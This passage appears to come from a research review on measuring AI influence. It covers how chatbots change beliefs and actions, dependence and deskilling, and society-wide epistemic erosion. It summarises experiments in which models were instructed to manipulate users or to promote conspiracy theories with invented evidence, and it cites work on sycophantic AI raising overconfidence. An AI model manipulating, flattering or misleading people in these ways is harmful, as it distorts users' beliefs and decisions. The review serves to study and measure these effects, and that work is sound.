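If about half of the participants sign, detecting a difference of four percentage points 80% of the time takes roughly 2,450 people in each group, which is within the range of the petition experiments. Researchers would need fewer people if each participant discussed several petitions and received the opposing facts for a randomly chosen subset of them. They could then compare each person's decisions across petitions, which would cancel out her general readiness to sign. They would have to assume that the facts about one petition did not affect how she thought about the next.

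The researchers should also randomise whether the AI encourages people to act, independently of whether it supplies facts. That would show whether a changed belief leads to more signatures when the AI also encourages the person to act. In the bank example, this kind of interaction between belief and the AI's other effects accounted for six points of withdrawals.

### Health, money and policy

The link between belief and action also depends on the subject. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The Google DeepMind team had Gemini 3 Pro argue for one side of a public policy, one of two investment funds, or one of two food supplements. The control group read cards that also argued for one side, so the study measured the AI's effect beyond that of written arguments.

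| Subject | Beliefs | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | AI changed more | AI raised willingness to sign a petition | No detectable difference in donations |
| Finance | AI changed more | No detectable difference in requests for an adviser | AI raised investment of a bonus |
| Health | Mixed, but more people switched sides when the AI had instructions to manipulate | No detectable difference in requests for an adviser | No detectable difference in payments for a trial supply |

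In health, some beliefs changed without a detectable change in either act. But the health cards were unusually persuasive, which left less for the AI to add. The charities, funds and supplements were also fictitious, and the researchers stopped participants from leaving the browser window to check. Participants who suspected that these were fictitious may have kept their money for that reason.

For the policy result, the researchers counted signatures for the side the AI had argued for, but each participant saw only a petition that matched the side they ended up on. Suppose 50% of people end up on the AI's side after reading the cards and 60% after talking to the AI, and 40% of people will sign any petition they agree with. Signatures for the AI's side then rise from 20% to 24%, although nobody has become more willing to sign. The study's design ensures that this part of the effect comes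 from changed beliefs. Hackenburg and his co-authors offered the same petition whatever a participant thought, so their experiments could show signing without a change of attitude.

### Donations against professional fundraisers

In their study comparing AI with debaters (see the previous section for the attitude results), Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could raise more money than professional canvassers. They hired 18 canvassers from a UK firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The 2,888 participants exchanged text messages with one of the canvassers, an AI that argued for donating, or an AI that discussed a neutral subject. Each participant could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

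The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. The canvassers worked in text, so the result may not carry over to doorstep conversations.

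In the first petition experiment, where the AI was told to get people to sign, donations rose by only 4.9% of the bonus. The two studies used different models and causes, but the gap suggests that an AI's effect on one act does not reliably predict its effect on another, even when both acts help a good cause.

The donation results alone do not show how much of the effect came from changed beliefs. Afterwards, participants rated their partner on 14 items covering seven possible reasons for giving, such as emotion, plans to act and evidence of what a donation achieves. They rated the AI higher on every item, so the ratings cannot show which reasons mattered, and may only reflect that people felt convinced.

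The effect also faded. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and could donate again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect by then, and the difference between them was 1.4 pence (−2.2 to 5.0). Monthly donations probably depend on a lasting change of belief, which a single donation doesn't require.

### From a stated vote to a vote

In the election experiments, about one in 25 American respondents changed how they said they would vote. A stated intention is closer to an act than an attitude is, but it isn't a vote. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments, most of them about health, that had changed people's intentions. Intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations on average and behaviour by 0.36. The changed intentions may account for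 only part of that shift in behaviour, because the interventions could also have affected behaviour in other ways.

For votes, an investigator would also need to know how many of the new preferences last until polling day and how many of the people who hold them turn out. Suppose half last and 60% of those people vote (both rates are invented). If 4% of the people who talked to the AI changed their stated preference, 1.2% would then vote differently. If they all switched in the same direction between two candidates, the margin would move by 2.4 points, as a share of everyone who had the conversation. People who change their minds after six minutes with a chatbot may well be less likely to vote than others.

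The secret ballot makes it hard to check whether people whose beliefs changed also voted differently. In the United States, official records show whether a person voted but not for whom. A researcher can therefore use individual records to test whether an AI got people to vote, but to test whether it changed their choice of candidate, she would have to assign the AI at random to whole voting districts and compare their results.

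### When a belief measure can stand in for an act

If researchers only want to know how an AI has changed people's beliefs, they can measure those beliefs directly. A belief measure can also help predict an act if researchers have already measured how often that belief leads to that act, in similar people and at similar stakes. The rate at which a belief leads people to sign petitions can't be used to predict bank withdrawals, because signing takes a minute and moving savings may take longer. Where nobody can observe the act, asking about a specific intention, such as whether a depositor plans to withdraw her money this week, is likely to be a better substitute than asking for her general opinion of the bank.

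Attitude measures are much less reliable for ranking AIs or strategies by their effect on behaviour, and finding no effect on attitudes does not rule out an effect on acts. In the bank example, 10% of depositors doubted the bank even without the AI, and half of them would have kept their money there. An assistant that prompted all the doubters to withdraw would raise the share of depositors withdrawing by five percentage points, but a survey of beliefs about the bank's soundness would show no change.

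## Measure dependence on AI

The petition and donation experiments each measured the results of a single conversation. Someone who consults an assistant every day for a year may also get worse at judging things on her own, which could change how she responds to the next thing it tells her.

### From use to dependence

A depositor *uses* an assistant when she asks it about her bank, and *relies* on it when she bases a belief or an act on its answer. She *over-relies* on it if she follows its answer when she would have done better to judge for herself or check elsewhere. *Dependence* is a state that develops with use. She is dependent if she now judges banks worse without the assistant than she would if she had never used it, or if she can no longer readily do without it. Either condition can hold without the other. A driver who always follows satellite navigation may lose her sense of direction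 without minding. Someone who shows a chatbot every text message before sending it may feel lost without it, yet still write good messages on her own.

Heavy use alone is weak evidence of dependence, and repeated use can reduce reliance. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) contrast automation bias, in which people accept a system's advice too readily, with alert fatigue, in which doctors who see many warnings start to ignore them. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure.

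### Give people wrong advice

The quickest test is to make the AI answer some questions wrongly and count how many people follow it. Researchers can calculate the result like a persuasion rate. If 40% of participants with the AI give its wrong answer, and 25% of those without it give the same answer, the advice increased errors by 15 percentage points. It therefore misled a fifth of the 75% who would otherwise have avoided the mistake.

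In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) recommends varying whether the AI's advice is correct independently of how hard the questions are, and reporting responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. If the AI's errors all fall on the hardest questions, a researcher can't tell trust in the AI from ignorance of the subject. If the AI is always right, the researcher can't tell whether its users would notice a mistake.

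The error rate matters too. If half the answers are wrong, participants may soon stop trusting the assistant, and Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which early mistakes had this effect. But if only one answer in 50 is wrong, about two-thirds of people who ask 20 questions will get no wrong answers. The test also measures reliance rather than dependence, since even a first-time user can follow bad advice.

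### Take the AI away

Suppose regular users of a fact-checking AI judge 85% of claims correctly with its help and 62% without it. Trattner calls this 23-point difference the Tool-Removal Cost, but warns that, despite its name, it doesn't measure lost skill or dependence. People who use a calculator would also do much worse at long division without it, even if they had never been any better at it.

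The order of the questions can also distort the gap. Trattner's example is a study of 552 American adults who judged four health claims with an AI and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% with one version of the AI and from 92.1% to 64.3% with another. Since the unaided claims always came last, tiredness may explain part of the drop. Trattner therefore recommends deciding at random when the AI is available.

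The test is much more informative if it includes a group that never had the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with 1,222 people, that included such a group. The other group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which could give every answer on request. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave both groups the same three problems.

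| Task | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but the AI could solve those problems for weak participants. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a test before anyone had the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six.

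Some of what remains may reflect lost patience rather than lost skill. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and people who had just lost the AI skipped more problems, although the difference in the second experiment could be due to chance. If they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain about half of each gap.

In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Some of the answer-seekers' poor results may reflect who they were rather than how they used the AI. People who had access to the AI but said they had not used it solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, and the AI can hardly have caused that. They were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though three easy questions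 beforehand had shown no significant difference.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes closer to separating the two explanations. In its logic-puzzle experiment, people asked a simulated AI for help more often when help was cheaper, and those who asked did worse after the help was removed. The number of requests mattered less than how much reasoning people still did for themselves. Because people chose whether to ask, it would be fairer to compare everyone offered cheap help with everyone offered expensive help than to compare those who asked with those who didn't.

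Taking the AI away doesn't always reveal harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no sign of harm in a randomised experiment, and modest gains among less educated participants. But the follow-up asked participants about the task they had just completed with the AI, so they could do well by remembering it. In another experiment that Trattner describes, Karny and colleagues found that an AI helped people with a series of decisions, and that their later performance without it was neither better nor worse.

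### Test unaided skill after a delay

A drop in performance just after people lose an AI may be gone by the next day. To find out whether they have lost skill, researchers have to wait, give them new problems, and compare them with people who never had the AI. In the fact-checking example, suppose users still score 62% without the AI some weeks later, while people who never had it score 70%:

- Benefit while the AI is available: 85 − 70 = 15 points
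- Cost when it is not: 70 − 62 = 8 points
- Drop when users lose it: 85 − 62 = 23 points

The 23-point drop combines the loss of the AI's help with the loss of users' own skill, and separating the two requires a comparison with the group without the AI. If that group had also scored 62%, the drop would have been the same, but the AI would not have reduced anyone's skill.

Wang and Baiocchi call the 15 points the global effect and the loss of 8 points the skilling effect. They divide the global effect into an immediate effect, which appears the first time someone gets the AI's help, and a habituation effect, which comes from repeated use. If first-time users scored 80%, the immediate effect would be 10 points and the habituation effect the other 5.

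These distinctions show why a common kind of trial, which gives the same person the AI for a random selection of cases, can overstate the AI's benefit. If using the AI for half of the cases is enough to lower her unaided accuracy to 62%, the measured benefit will be 23 points, although introducing the AI raised her accuracy by only 15 points. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the AI, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at different times. They have tested it only in simulations.

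Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is available. If it is available for a share p of the claims, users average 85p + 62(1 − p), which exceeds 70 once p is above about 35%. Losing some skill is then worthwhile on average, but the calculation assumes that mistakes do equal harm whenever they happen. That assumption fails if the service is most likely to go down during a banking crisis, when good judgement matters most.

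Trattner defines the Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) as the effect of earlier practice on later unaided judgements of new claims:

ETE = E[Y(c)] − E[Y(k)]

Here Y is accuracy in the delayed test, c is practice with the AI, and k is whatever the comparison group did instead. In the fact-checking example, the effect is −8 points. The choice of k can change the result. In an example Trattner invented, people score 70% after practising with the AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no extra practice. The effect is zero compared with practising alone and +10 points compared with not practising. If the AI also gives its users an immediate advantage, Trattner says the extra ability is "on loan" relative to practising alone, though the users have still learned something.

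Nobody has yet validated this framework on people. In the study of 552 adults, 474 returned after a median of eight days to judge 16 new health claims without the AI. Some had earlier seen the AI's verdict first, while others had seen the evidence and made their own judgement before seeing the verdict. Judging first did not detectably help. People who had done so had 21% lower odds of a correct answer than those who had seen the verdict first, with an interval from 38% lower to about the same. The study had no group without extra practice, so it cannot show whether either version built or eroded skill.

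### Pupils and doctors

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports the best-known classroom trial. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. All then took a test on their own.

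KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the test. These differences are relative, so if pupils without AI scored 60%, a result 17% worse would be about 50%. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did as well on the test as pupils who had practised without AI.

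The trial shows that unrestricted AI help can leave people learning less than they otherwise would. It doesn't show that they lost anything they already knew, or how long the gap lasted. It also suggests that people are poor judges of their own dependence, since pupils who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Other learners show a similar pattern. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. After they adopted AI, their homework scores rose while closed-book exam scores fell. Pupils chose when to adopt it, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how their scores would have changed without it. In a much smaller randomised trial, Shen and Tamkin had 52 people program with an unfamiliar software library. According to *Brainrot* (2026), those with AI understood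 the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it, and they did not work significantly faster.

Losing a skill is called deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that each act of delegation may be reasonable, and even efficient, while together they erode the skill. The main field evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI that helps doctors spot polyps. The researchers compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

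The share of these patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* gives an interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. Older patients and men are more likely to have adenomas, but differences in age and sex do not seem to explain the fall. The odds of finding an adenoma, calculated from the raw figures, were 27% lower after the AI arrived. They were 31% lower in an analysis that accounted for age and sex.

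The colonoscopy study is a good reason to keep testing doctors without AI, but weak evidence that AI made them worse. *Brainrot* concludes that the AI substantially reduced the doctors' abilities, and mentions that the centres assigned colonoscopies to AI or no AI at random. However, they did this only after the AI arrived, and the six-point drop compares patients seen before its arrival with patients seen after, who were not randomly assigned to those two groups. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. The patients differed in other ways that affect detection, and the study involved only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

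A better design would introduce the AI to different teams at random times, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes for tools that check work for errors. At any moment, researchers could then compare teams that have the AI with teams still waiting for it, which would separate lost skill from changes in patients or season. Giving randomly chosen teams extra practice without the AI would show whether practice prevents the loss. The study would have to be large, because in the paper's illustration, a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases measures a team's detection score only to within about 0.8, while the expected loss per period is 0.37.

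### Look for handed-over judgement in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people hand over their judgement in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude read and rated the conversations to protect users' privacy. One scale measured reliance and dependency, from treating the AI as one tool among many to being unable to get through the day without it.

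The researchers also rated whether a conversation could distort someone's view of reality, for example because the AI confirmed a delusion. They rated the risk severe in 0.076% of conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a figure they assume for illustration, that would be 76,000 a day. Users showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some, for instance, regretted sending a message the AI had written because it did not sound like them.

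These two rates do not separate AI's influence on beliefs from its effect on events. The 0.048% includes some acts, because the researchers counted acting on a false belief as a sign of the belief. The 0.018% is closer to a direct effect on events, since people can send a message the AI wrote even if the AI hasn't changed their beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues think both rates are probably underestimates, because people who later regret following an AI may never return to tell it so. But errors could inflate rates this small. If Claude wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a 0.05% rate. Claude's ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this check is too coarse to rule out such errors.

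More dependent users had higher rates of both distortion risk and actual distortion. Dependence may have made them easier to mislead, or a crisis may have led them both to rely on the AI and to accept what it told them. The researchers couldn't distinguish between these explanations because they saw each conversation in isolation and had no comparison group. Their method also misses anyone who has lost a skill without complaining about it.

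Belief offloading is a deeper form of handing over judgement, in which someone holds a belief because an AI endorses it, and may keep it only as long as the AI does. Guingrich and colleagues distinguish it from delegation, in which a person asks an AI to collect the arguments but still decides for herself. Someone who offloads beliefs may also let the AI decide which news sources to trust, and then form many other beliefs from those sources.

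This concept's authors have not tested it on people. One possible test would be to tell users that the assistant had reversed its view on a harmless question, without giving them any new reasons. People who had only delegated the research should want to know why, while those who had offloaded the belief should change their minds without asking. But someone might also change her mind because she reasonably assumes the assistant has found new evidence.

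### When relying on an AI is rational

Relying on a source that is usually right makes sense, and people do it with doctors, maps and encyclopaedias. If an assistant answers 90% of questions correctly and its user would answer 70% correctly alone, she will get more answers right by following it every time, unless she can tell when it is wrong. On this view, a good policy will still sometimes lead her to follow bad advice. Losing a skill need not be harmful either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

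So counting how often people follow wrong advice can't distinguish good reliance from bad. In this invented example, three people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with that assistant's help.

| User | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 100% | 100% | 90 |
| Doubts at random | 85% | 85% | 78 |
| Doubts selectively | 98% | 30% | 95 |

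The person who doubts at random follows wrong advice less often than the person who follows everything, but gets 12 more answers wrong. The third user's reliance is good because she is more likely to follow advice when it is correct than when it is wrong.

Most people can't spot individual errors in subjects they know little about, but their reliance can still depend on how accurate the assistant is overall. A researcher could test this by making the assistant less accurate on one low-stakes subject and showing people the correct answers afterwards. If they start checking its answers on that subject but still trust it on others, their reliance depends on its accuracy. If they follow it just as often when it is right only 60% of the time, they were just lucky that it was reliable before.

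The defence also assumes that users have an independent way to find out how reliable the assistant is. A depositor who checks its warning about her bank against news sites it recommended is not checking independently. The skill she most needs to keep may be as simple as knowing where else to look. Losing the ability to analyse a bank's accounts matters little if she never had to do it, but if she can no longer tell a regulator's website from a rumour, she can't notice when the assistant becomes unreliable.

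### How dependence changes later influence

Dependence on an AI can strengthen both its influence on beliefs and its effect on events, which makes the two harder to separate. Suppose an assistant warns that a bank is unsound. Among new users, the warning raises the share who doubt the bank by 10 percentage points, and doubt makes a person 40 points more likely to withdraw money, so withdrawals rise by four points. After a year, users check the assistant's claims less and let it handle their payments. The same warning now raises doubt by 30 points, and doubt makes a person 60 points more likely to withdraw, so withdrawals rise by 18 points. An experiment on new users would have missed most of this later effect.

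Highly dependent users may also do what the assistant suggests without forming any view of the bank, which adds withdrawals that no survey of beliefs would explain. Because the AI helped create the dependence, adjusting for it statistically does not make the split into natural effects valid, just as adjusting for trust did not.

Dependence also gives "without the AI" two meanings. Suppose 23% of depositors withdraw after the warning, and 5% would have withdrawn if the assistant had never existed. If the assistant had gone silent that day, 8% might have withdrawn, because people who had lost the habit of checking rumours would have believed one they heard elsewhere. Compared with a world that never had the assistant, its effect is 18 points, which is the relevant figure for judging whether society would have been better off without it. Compared with switching it off, the effect is 15 points,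 which is how much an emergency shutdown would have reduced withdrawals.

Researchers could measure how much dependence strengthens later influence by randomising twice. They would randomly assign some people to use the assistant for several months and others to go without it, then give everyone access and randomly choose half of each group to receive a harmless but surprising claim from it. If the claim moved beliefs by 10 points among new users and 30 among experienced ones, months of use would account for the extra 20. Researchers could also ask everyone to make a small choice that depends on the claim, such as between two fictitious savings accounts, to see whether months of use had made actions easier to influence too. However, many people already use AI every day, so the group without the assistant would have to give it up for months, and those willing to are probably the least dependent.

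## Measure epistemic erosion

*Epistemic erosion* is a lasting loss in a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and correct false ones. It can happen even if everyone's individual judgment stays as good as ever, because that ability also depends on people making different mistakes, knowing whom to trust and correcting one another. In *AI Epistemic Risks* (2026), Yang, Casper and colleagues trace the danger to three mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation, delegating thinking to AI, and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas people and AI systems draw on. They expect these mechanisms to amplify one another.

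An investigator who knows the mechanisms still has to decide what to measure, and can start by dividing a society's ability to know into five parts.

| Part | What to measure | Sign of erosion in the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often people are right about factual claims | More depositors believe that a sound bank is failing |
| Calibration | Whether people are right as often as their confidence implies | Depositors who are 90% sure are right 60% of the time |
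| Diversity | How far people's errors and sources differ | Depositors all repeat the same wrong figure |
| Trust that tracks reliability | How much more people trust reliable sources than unreliable ones | Depositors trust a rumour as much as the regulator |
| Speed of correction | How long it takes half of those with a false belief to drop it | The rumour survives for months after the bank publishes its accounts |

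### Accuracy

The conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues show why we can't tell from the size of a belief change whether it is a loss. The table gives the average change in belief, on a 100-point scale, when the AI argued for or against a theory in the first three experiments.

| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
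| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, the AI raised and lowered belief by about the same amount, 12 or 13 points. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so nearly all the rises in belief made people less accurate and nearly all the falls made them more accurate. Recording only the size of the shift would miss this difference.

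Instructing the AI to be accurate cut the harm by roughly two-thirds and left the benefit about the same. The share of false claims in the AI's arguments for a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was told both to argue for a theory and to be accurate, it did not argue for the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, it was 64% as effective as it was without the accuracy instruction.

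Accurate claims could mislead too. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. An AI can select true but suggestive facts and leave out context. A fact-checker who scores each sentence separately may therefore find few errors in a conversation that leaves someone with a false belief.

The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

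These experiments are a flawed test of accuracy, because an AI that argued against every conspiracy theory, including the few true ones, would score almost perfectly. A better test mixes true and false claims, as the British trial of chatbots and search engines did.

### Calibration

People are well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely turn out to be true 80% of the time. Suppose two depositors each judge 100 claims and get 60 right. One says she is 60% sure each time and the other says 90%. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The first depositor scores 0.24 and the second scores 0.33. A test that counts only correct answers would rate them the same, although the second is more likely to move her savings because of a mistaken belief.

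There is less evidence on calibration than on accuracy. The Turkish pupils who practised with ChatGPT overestimated how much they had learned. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) cites a 2025 preprint by Rathje and colleagues, which reports that sycophantic AI, which tells users what they want to hear, increases overconfidence and makes attitudes more extreme. Greater confidence is a loss only if it exceeds accuracy, so researchers have to measure it on questions with known answers rather than infer overconfidence from attitudes towards a policy.

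### Errors that people share

Elections and markets pool the judgements of many people, which works best if their errors cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people estimate what percentage of a bank's loans will never be repaid, and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by 0.3 points.

If everyone consults the same assistant, their errors will probably become correlated. The variance of the average's error is then

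s² / n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where s is a person's typical error, n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. Dividing n by the expression in brackets gives the number of independent people whose average would be equally precise:

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05) = 19.6

With a correlation ρ of 0.05, the average is about as informative as one from 20 independent people, and it is typically wrong by 2.3 points. Adding people hardly helps, because the effective number of independent people cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here, even in a country of millions.

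Individual tests would miss this, since each person is still typically wrong by 10 points. Errors have a correlation of 0.05 if a shared mistake accounts for 5% of the variance in each person's error. Here, the assistant would typically push everyone's estimate of a given bank in the same direction by about 2.2 points. Nobody would notice so small a push among errors of 10 points, but averaging the estimates would not remove it.

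The AI could even improve each person's judgement while making the average of those judgements less accurate. If the typical individual error fell from 10 points to 8 while the correlation between people's errors rose from zero to 0.05, the average would typically be wrong by 1.8 points, nearly six times as much as before.

People's errors were already correlated before AI, because they read the same newspapers and repeated the same rumours, so a comparison that treats those errors as independent overstates how accurate their average answer was. In a large group, the squared error of the average is roughly s² × ρ, where s is the typical size of an individual's error and ρ is the correlation between different people's errors. If an AI reduces the typical error from 10 points to 8 but raises the correlation from 0.05 to 0.078, the average is about as accurate as before. To find out which effect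 is larger, researchers could randomly assign people to use a chatbot or a search engine, ask everyone the same questions with known answers, and compare the errors of both individuals and group averages.

Using different assistants may not restore independence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested models from six companies and found no significant overall difference in how they shifted people's policy views. This is a reason not to treat six assistants as six independent sources, though it doesn't prove that the models make the same mistakes.

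Writing shows the same tension between individual and collective results. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, a study cited in *Argument Collapse* (2026), reports both effects in its title. But similar prose is weak evidence of similar beliefs, since two people who disagree can both ask an AI to tidy their sentences. A loss of diversity is also not always a loss of knowledge. If an AI persuaded everyone to give up a false conspiracy theory, opinion would become more uniform and more accurate.

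### When people and models learn from each other

Convergence might reinforce itself. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, start from the fact that developers train models on what people write and prefer, while people adopt some of what the models tell them. A user may then hear an opinion that the model learned from people like her, mistake it for independent confirmation, and become more confident. The next model learns from her increased confidence.

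In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. The people receive new, imperfect evidence in every round, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result back to them. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means "as trustworthy as my own". With N − 1 people, the group settles on a false value if

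(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

For 100 people, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1. New evidence accumulates at a steady rate, but double-counted confidence grows by a constant factor each round, so early mistakes eventually outweigh all later evidence. In simulations where the product was exactly 1, the group still moved towards the truth but became overconfident.

Qiu and his co-authors note that people and AI may give each opinion less weight as the group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet in a country of millions than it looks. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than its users. In another simulation, 100 copies of a small language model played people who consulted an authority that secretly drew its views from theirs. Opinions converged near one extreme or the other on all four topics. This shows that the feedback can occur among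 language models, but people may change their opinions less readily.

For evidence from real use, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages into a tree and measured how widely the concepts were spread across it, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are unrelated. For example, if a tree has 10,000 concepts and the messages only use concepts scattered across one branch of 100, the measure is 0.5.

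For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether the trend bent on the days when the website switched to a new version of a model, since most other influences change gradually. It bent downwards at all three switches they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis estimated a loss of diversity, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant.

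The researchers call this early evidence. The data record what people typed, not what they believed. If a new version is better at certain tasks, users would bring it more of those tasks, and their messages would become more alike without anyone changing their mind.

### Fewer public sources

People's errors also become more alike if they have fewer sources to check against. When a chatbot answers a question privately, the next person can't find that answer. An answer on a public website can help thousands of readers, some of whom may correct it, and developers use such websites to train AI.

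*Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) cites an estimate by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, fell by 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They compared Stack Overflow with similar websites for Russian and Chinese users, who could not easily access ChatGPT.

A fall in the number of posts can still overstate the loss of knowledge. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises research which found that the decline was concentrated among newer users, and that the remaining questions were more complex and better documented. If chatbots answer only routine questions that the website has already answered many times, little knowledge is lost. The larger danger is that newcomers who never post will not become the experts who answer difficult questions ten years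 later.

Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller website about software for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, may show what a shrinking supply of answers looks like. Questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. But *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) also reports that the most experienced users' share of accepted answers had already dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022. AI assistants that could write code only arrived at the end of that period, so they can't explain the drop.

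The results for Wikipedia are mixed. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and Siderius, 2025) compared articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers on the same subject with articles that did not. Among newly created, popular articles, editing and readership fell more for those that resembled ChatGPT's answers, as one would expect if readers were replacing Wikipedia with the chatbot.

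*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) examined the pages where editors of the English Wikipedia discuss policy and organise their work. When ChatGPT appeared, edits to these project pages fell by 22% relative to edits to articles, and edits to the associated discussion pages fell by 25%. Discussion of individual articles rose by about 11%, and none of these changes became a long-term trend. The comparison is also hard to interpret because editors may have used ChatGPT to write more article text, which would make the other pages appear to decline even if activity there stayed the same.

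### Trust that tracks reliability

The useful measure of epistemic erosion is the gap in trust between good and bad sources. Total trust is a poor indicator, because a society that trusts everything is no better off than one that trusts nothing. Suppose a regulator is right 99% of the time and a gossip account 60% of the time. If people believe 95% of what the regulator publishes and 40% of what the gossip account posts, the gap is 55 points. If AI summaries then present both in the same confident style, and people come to believe 85% of the regulator's claims and 80% of the gossip account's, the gap shrinks to five points even though average trust has risen.

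*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) explains why AI might narrow the gap. A search engine returns documents and leaves users to judge them, while a chatbot merges its sources into one fluent answer. People may judge that answer by how plausible it sounds instead of how well its sources support it. The argument is conceptual and partly rests on the disputed claim that language models form no beliefs or models of the world.

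In the first conspiracy experiment, people's trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after an AI misled them by arguing for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 points after an AI argued against one. People rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and considered both AIs about equally unbiased. The same paper's analysis of all four experiments found slightly more trust after the AI argued against a theory, so it is unclear which AI gained more trust, but the difference was small in both analyses.

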